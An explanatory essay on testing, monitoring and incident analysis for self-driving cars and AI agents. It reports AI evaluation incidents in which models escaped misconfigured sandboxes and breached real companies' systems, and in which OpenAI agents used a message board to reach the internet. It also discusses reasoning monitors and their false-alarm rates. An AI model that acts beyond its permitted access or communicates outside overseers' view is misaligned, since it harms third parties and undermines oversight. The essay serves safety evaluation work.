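OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026), the evaluations were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments. But the environments were misconfigured, and the models could reach the internet.

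The main fault here was in the description of the domain. The models had permission to attack fictional targets, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that they mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. Paganini adds that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Developers can test for this safely by planting such evidence in an isolated simulation and checking whether the model stops.

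### Roads and sandboxes

A wrong setting can't take a self-driving car off the road network and into another company's computers. Software does define part of the car's domain. For example, Waymo shows its approved service area in northern California as a map, and a mistake in that map might send a car down the wrong street. But the car would still have to drive there at road speed, and people could see it.

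An agent's boundary consists almost entirely of software. If that software has a fault or a wrong setting, the agent can reach distant systems within seconds, and their owners may not notice. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Developers therefore have to verify the "no internet access" requirement before they rely on any result from inside the sandbox.

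They can start by trying to connect to an outside computer from inside the sandbox, which should fail. They can also test the tests, much as the shop did with its refund limits, by removing one network restriction at a time from a copy of the sandbox and checking whether any test fails. This would catch many configuration errors, but it can't show that the boundary will hold against an agent that is looking for weaknesses, because testers can only try the routes they think of.

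The evidence that a sandbox is secure also gets weaker as models improve, whereas a kerb doesn't need retesting when a car's software improves. If one model fails to escape in 3,000 runs, that is little evidence that a successor better at finding security flaws would fail too.

### Monitoring for departure from the domain

A monitor compares current conditions with the domain while the system runs. For the bus, a rain sensor can trigger a response when rainfall exceeds 2.5 mm per hour. Where no single sensor is enough, the monitor can calculate how unusual an input is compared with the training data and raise an alarm above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more departures from the domain but causes more false alarms.

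The domains that Christensen and colleagues derived from aircraft recordings show how large this trade-off can be. If used as monitors, they would have caught 99.4% of departures in one experiment but raised false alarms for 41% of permitted conditions in another. Ordinary flights should cause fewer false alarms because they resemble the recordings more closely.

The monitor for the evacuation agent made neither kind of error on its 400 generated traces, but Kekatos and colleagues designed both the monitor and the attacks.

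When departures from the tested domain are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model was involved in one of the three incidents, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would have raised 141 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 25 would have been real.

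People can read 147 transcripts. But if the monitor checked each of a run's 100 actions separately, at the same 0.1% rate, it would flag almost 10% of the harmless runs, or about 13,400. Stopping every flagged run automatically would then make the evaluation hard to use.

False alarms also cause problems on the road, because a car that stops for no reason blocks traffic. Waymo's cars had a feature meant to prevent a similar problem, blocking buses, and it contributed to the school-bus violations. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk after a collision. Developers therefore have to test the response to an alarm in every condition that might trigger it, including false alarms.

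Detection also doesn't help unless the system responds correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

A similar problem occurred among staff at OpenAI. One team noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The security team closed one known weakness and the company rebuilt the affected service, but agents were on the internet again by 8 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in came 11 days later, on 19 July.

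OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor, which checks the reasoning that models write before they act, better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour. If OpenAI measured the detection rate on records from the incident, the result would probably overstate how well the monitor detects new kinds of departure.

### Turning a failure into new tests

Suppose the driverless bus fails to stop for a person lying in the road, after its developers had tested all 60 permitted combinations in its domain. They could use the failure as follows:

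1. Reproduce it in the simulator with the old software. If the simulated bus stops correctly, the simulator is missing something too.
2. Add "person lying down" as a fourth kind of road user. The domain now has 80 permitted combinations, so coverage falls from 100% to 75%.
3. Search old recordings for the same condition, to find out how often it occurs and whether the bus came close to failing before.
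4. Change the software, then run the 20 new combinations and repeat the other 60.

Coverage falls in step 2 even though the bus is no worse than before. The old figure overstated coverage because the list was incomplete.

Repeating the tests in step 4 matters because a repair can break something else, as Waymo's August release did. The developers should also vary details such as where the person is lying and what hides them from view, because otherwise a repair that works only for the original scene would pass.

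After the flooded road, Waymo restricted the domain before changing its software. That same day, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Restricting the domain is quicker than retraining a network or rewriting a program, but it works only if the company can predict where the water will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

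In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. These failures were systematic, so any car with the same software could repeat the mistake at the same site.

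Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. Then three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another car, on a different freeway, tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from all the state's freeways until it could show that its corrections worked.

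Public accounts don't show whether the November cars failed for the same reason as those in May. If they did, the update was inadequate. Otherwise, "construction zone" is too broad to be a single item in a coverage list, because a car can fail in one by missing a sign, entering a gap between cones or ranking a hazard wrongly.

### Incidents that nobody counts

Investigators see only the failures that somebody notices and reports. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so violations there are much more likely to be recorded than in a city without such cameras. NHTSA opened its original school-bus investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Given how far the cars drive, the agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before.

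Agent incidents are even easier to miss. Anthropic's earliest one happened in April, but the company didn't find it until it searched its records in July. A company that hasn't searched may report no incidents and look safer than one that has.

The companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood Research examined, and the investigators spent six days in total on its premises. METR has since called for deeper investigations into root causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a recall form for cars, Cruise entered "not reported" in the field for the cause of the defect, although it described the error elsewhere on the form.

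A count of failures also means little without exposure, the number of miles or encounters in which a failure could have happened. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

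The best figure for how often Waymo's vehicles encounter school buses is vague. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as citing "thousands" of encounters a week. The 12 citations in the recall fell within about seven weeks. The rate would be about one citation per 1,750 encounters at 3,000 encounters a week, or one per 5,250 at 9,000. The true violation rate is probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

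Without exposure figures, it is also hard to tell whether the November 2025 update helped. NHTSA reported that most incidents came after the update but gave no counts. For example, there might have been 40 incidents in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the update's completion, and 60 since. If those 60 were spread over the following year, the rate fell from 4.4 a week to 1.2. If they all happened before March, when Waymo says the citations stopped, the rate stayed at about four a week until then and the update hardly helped.
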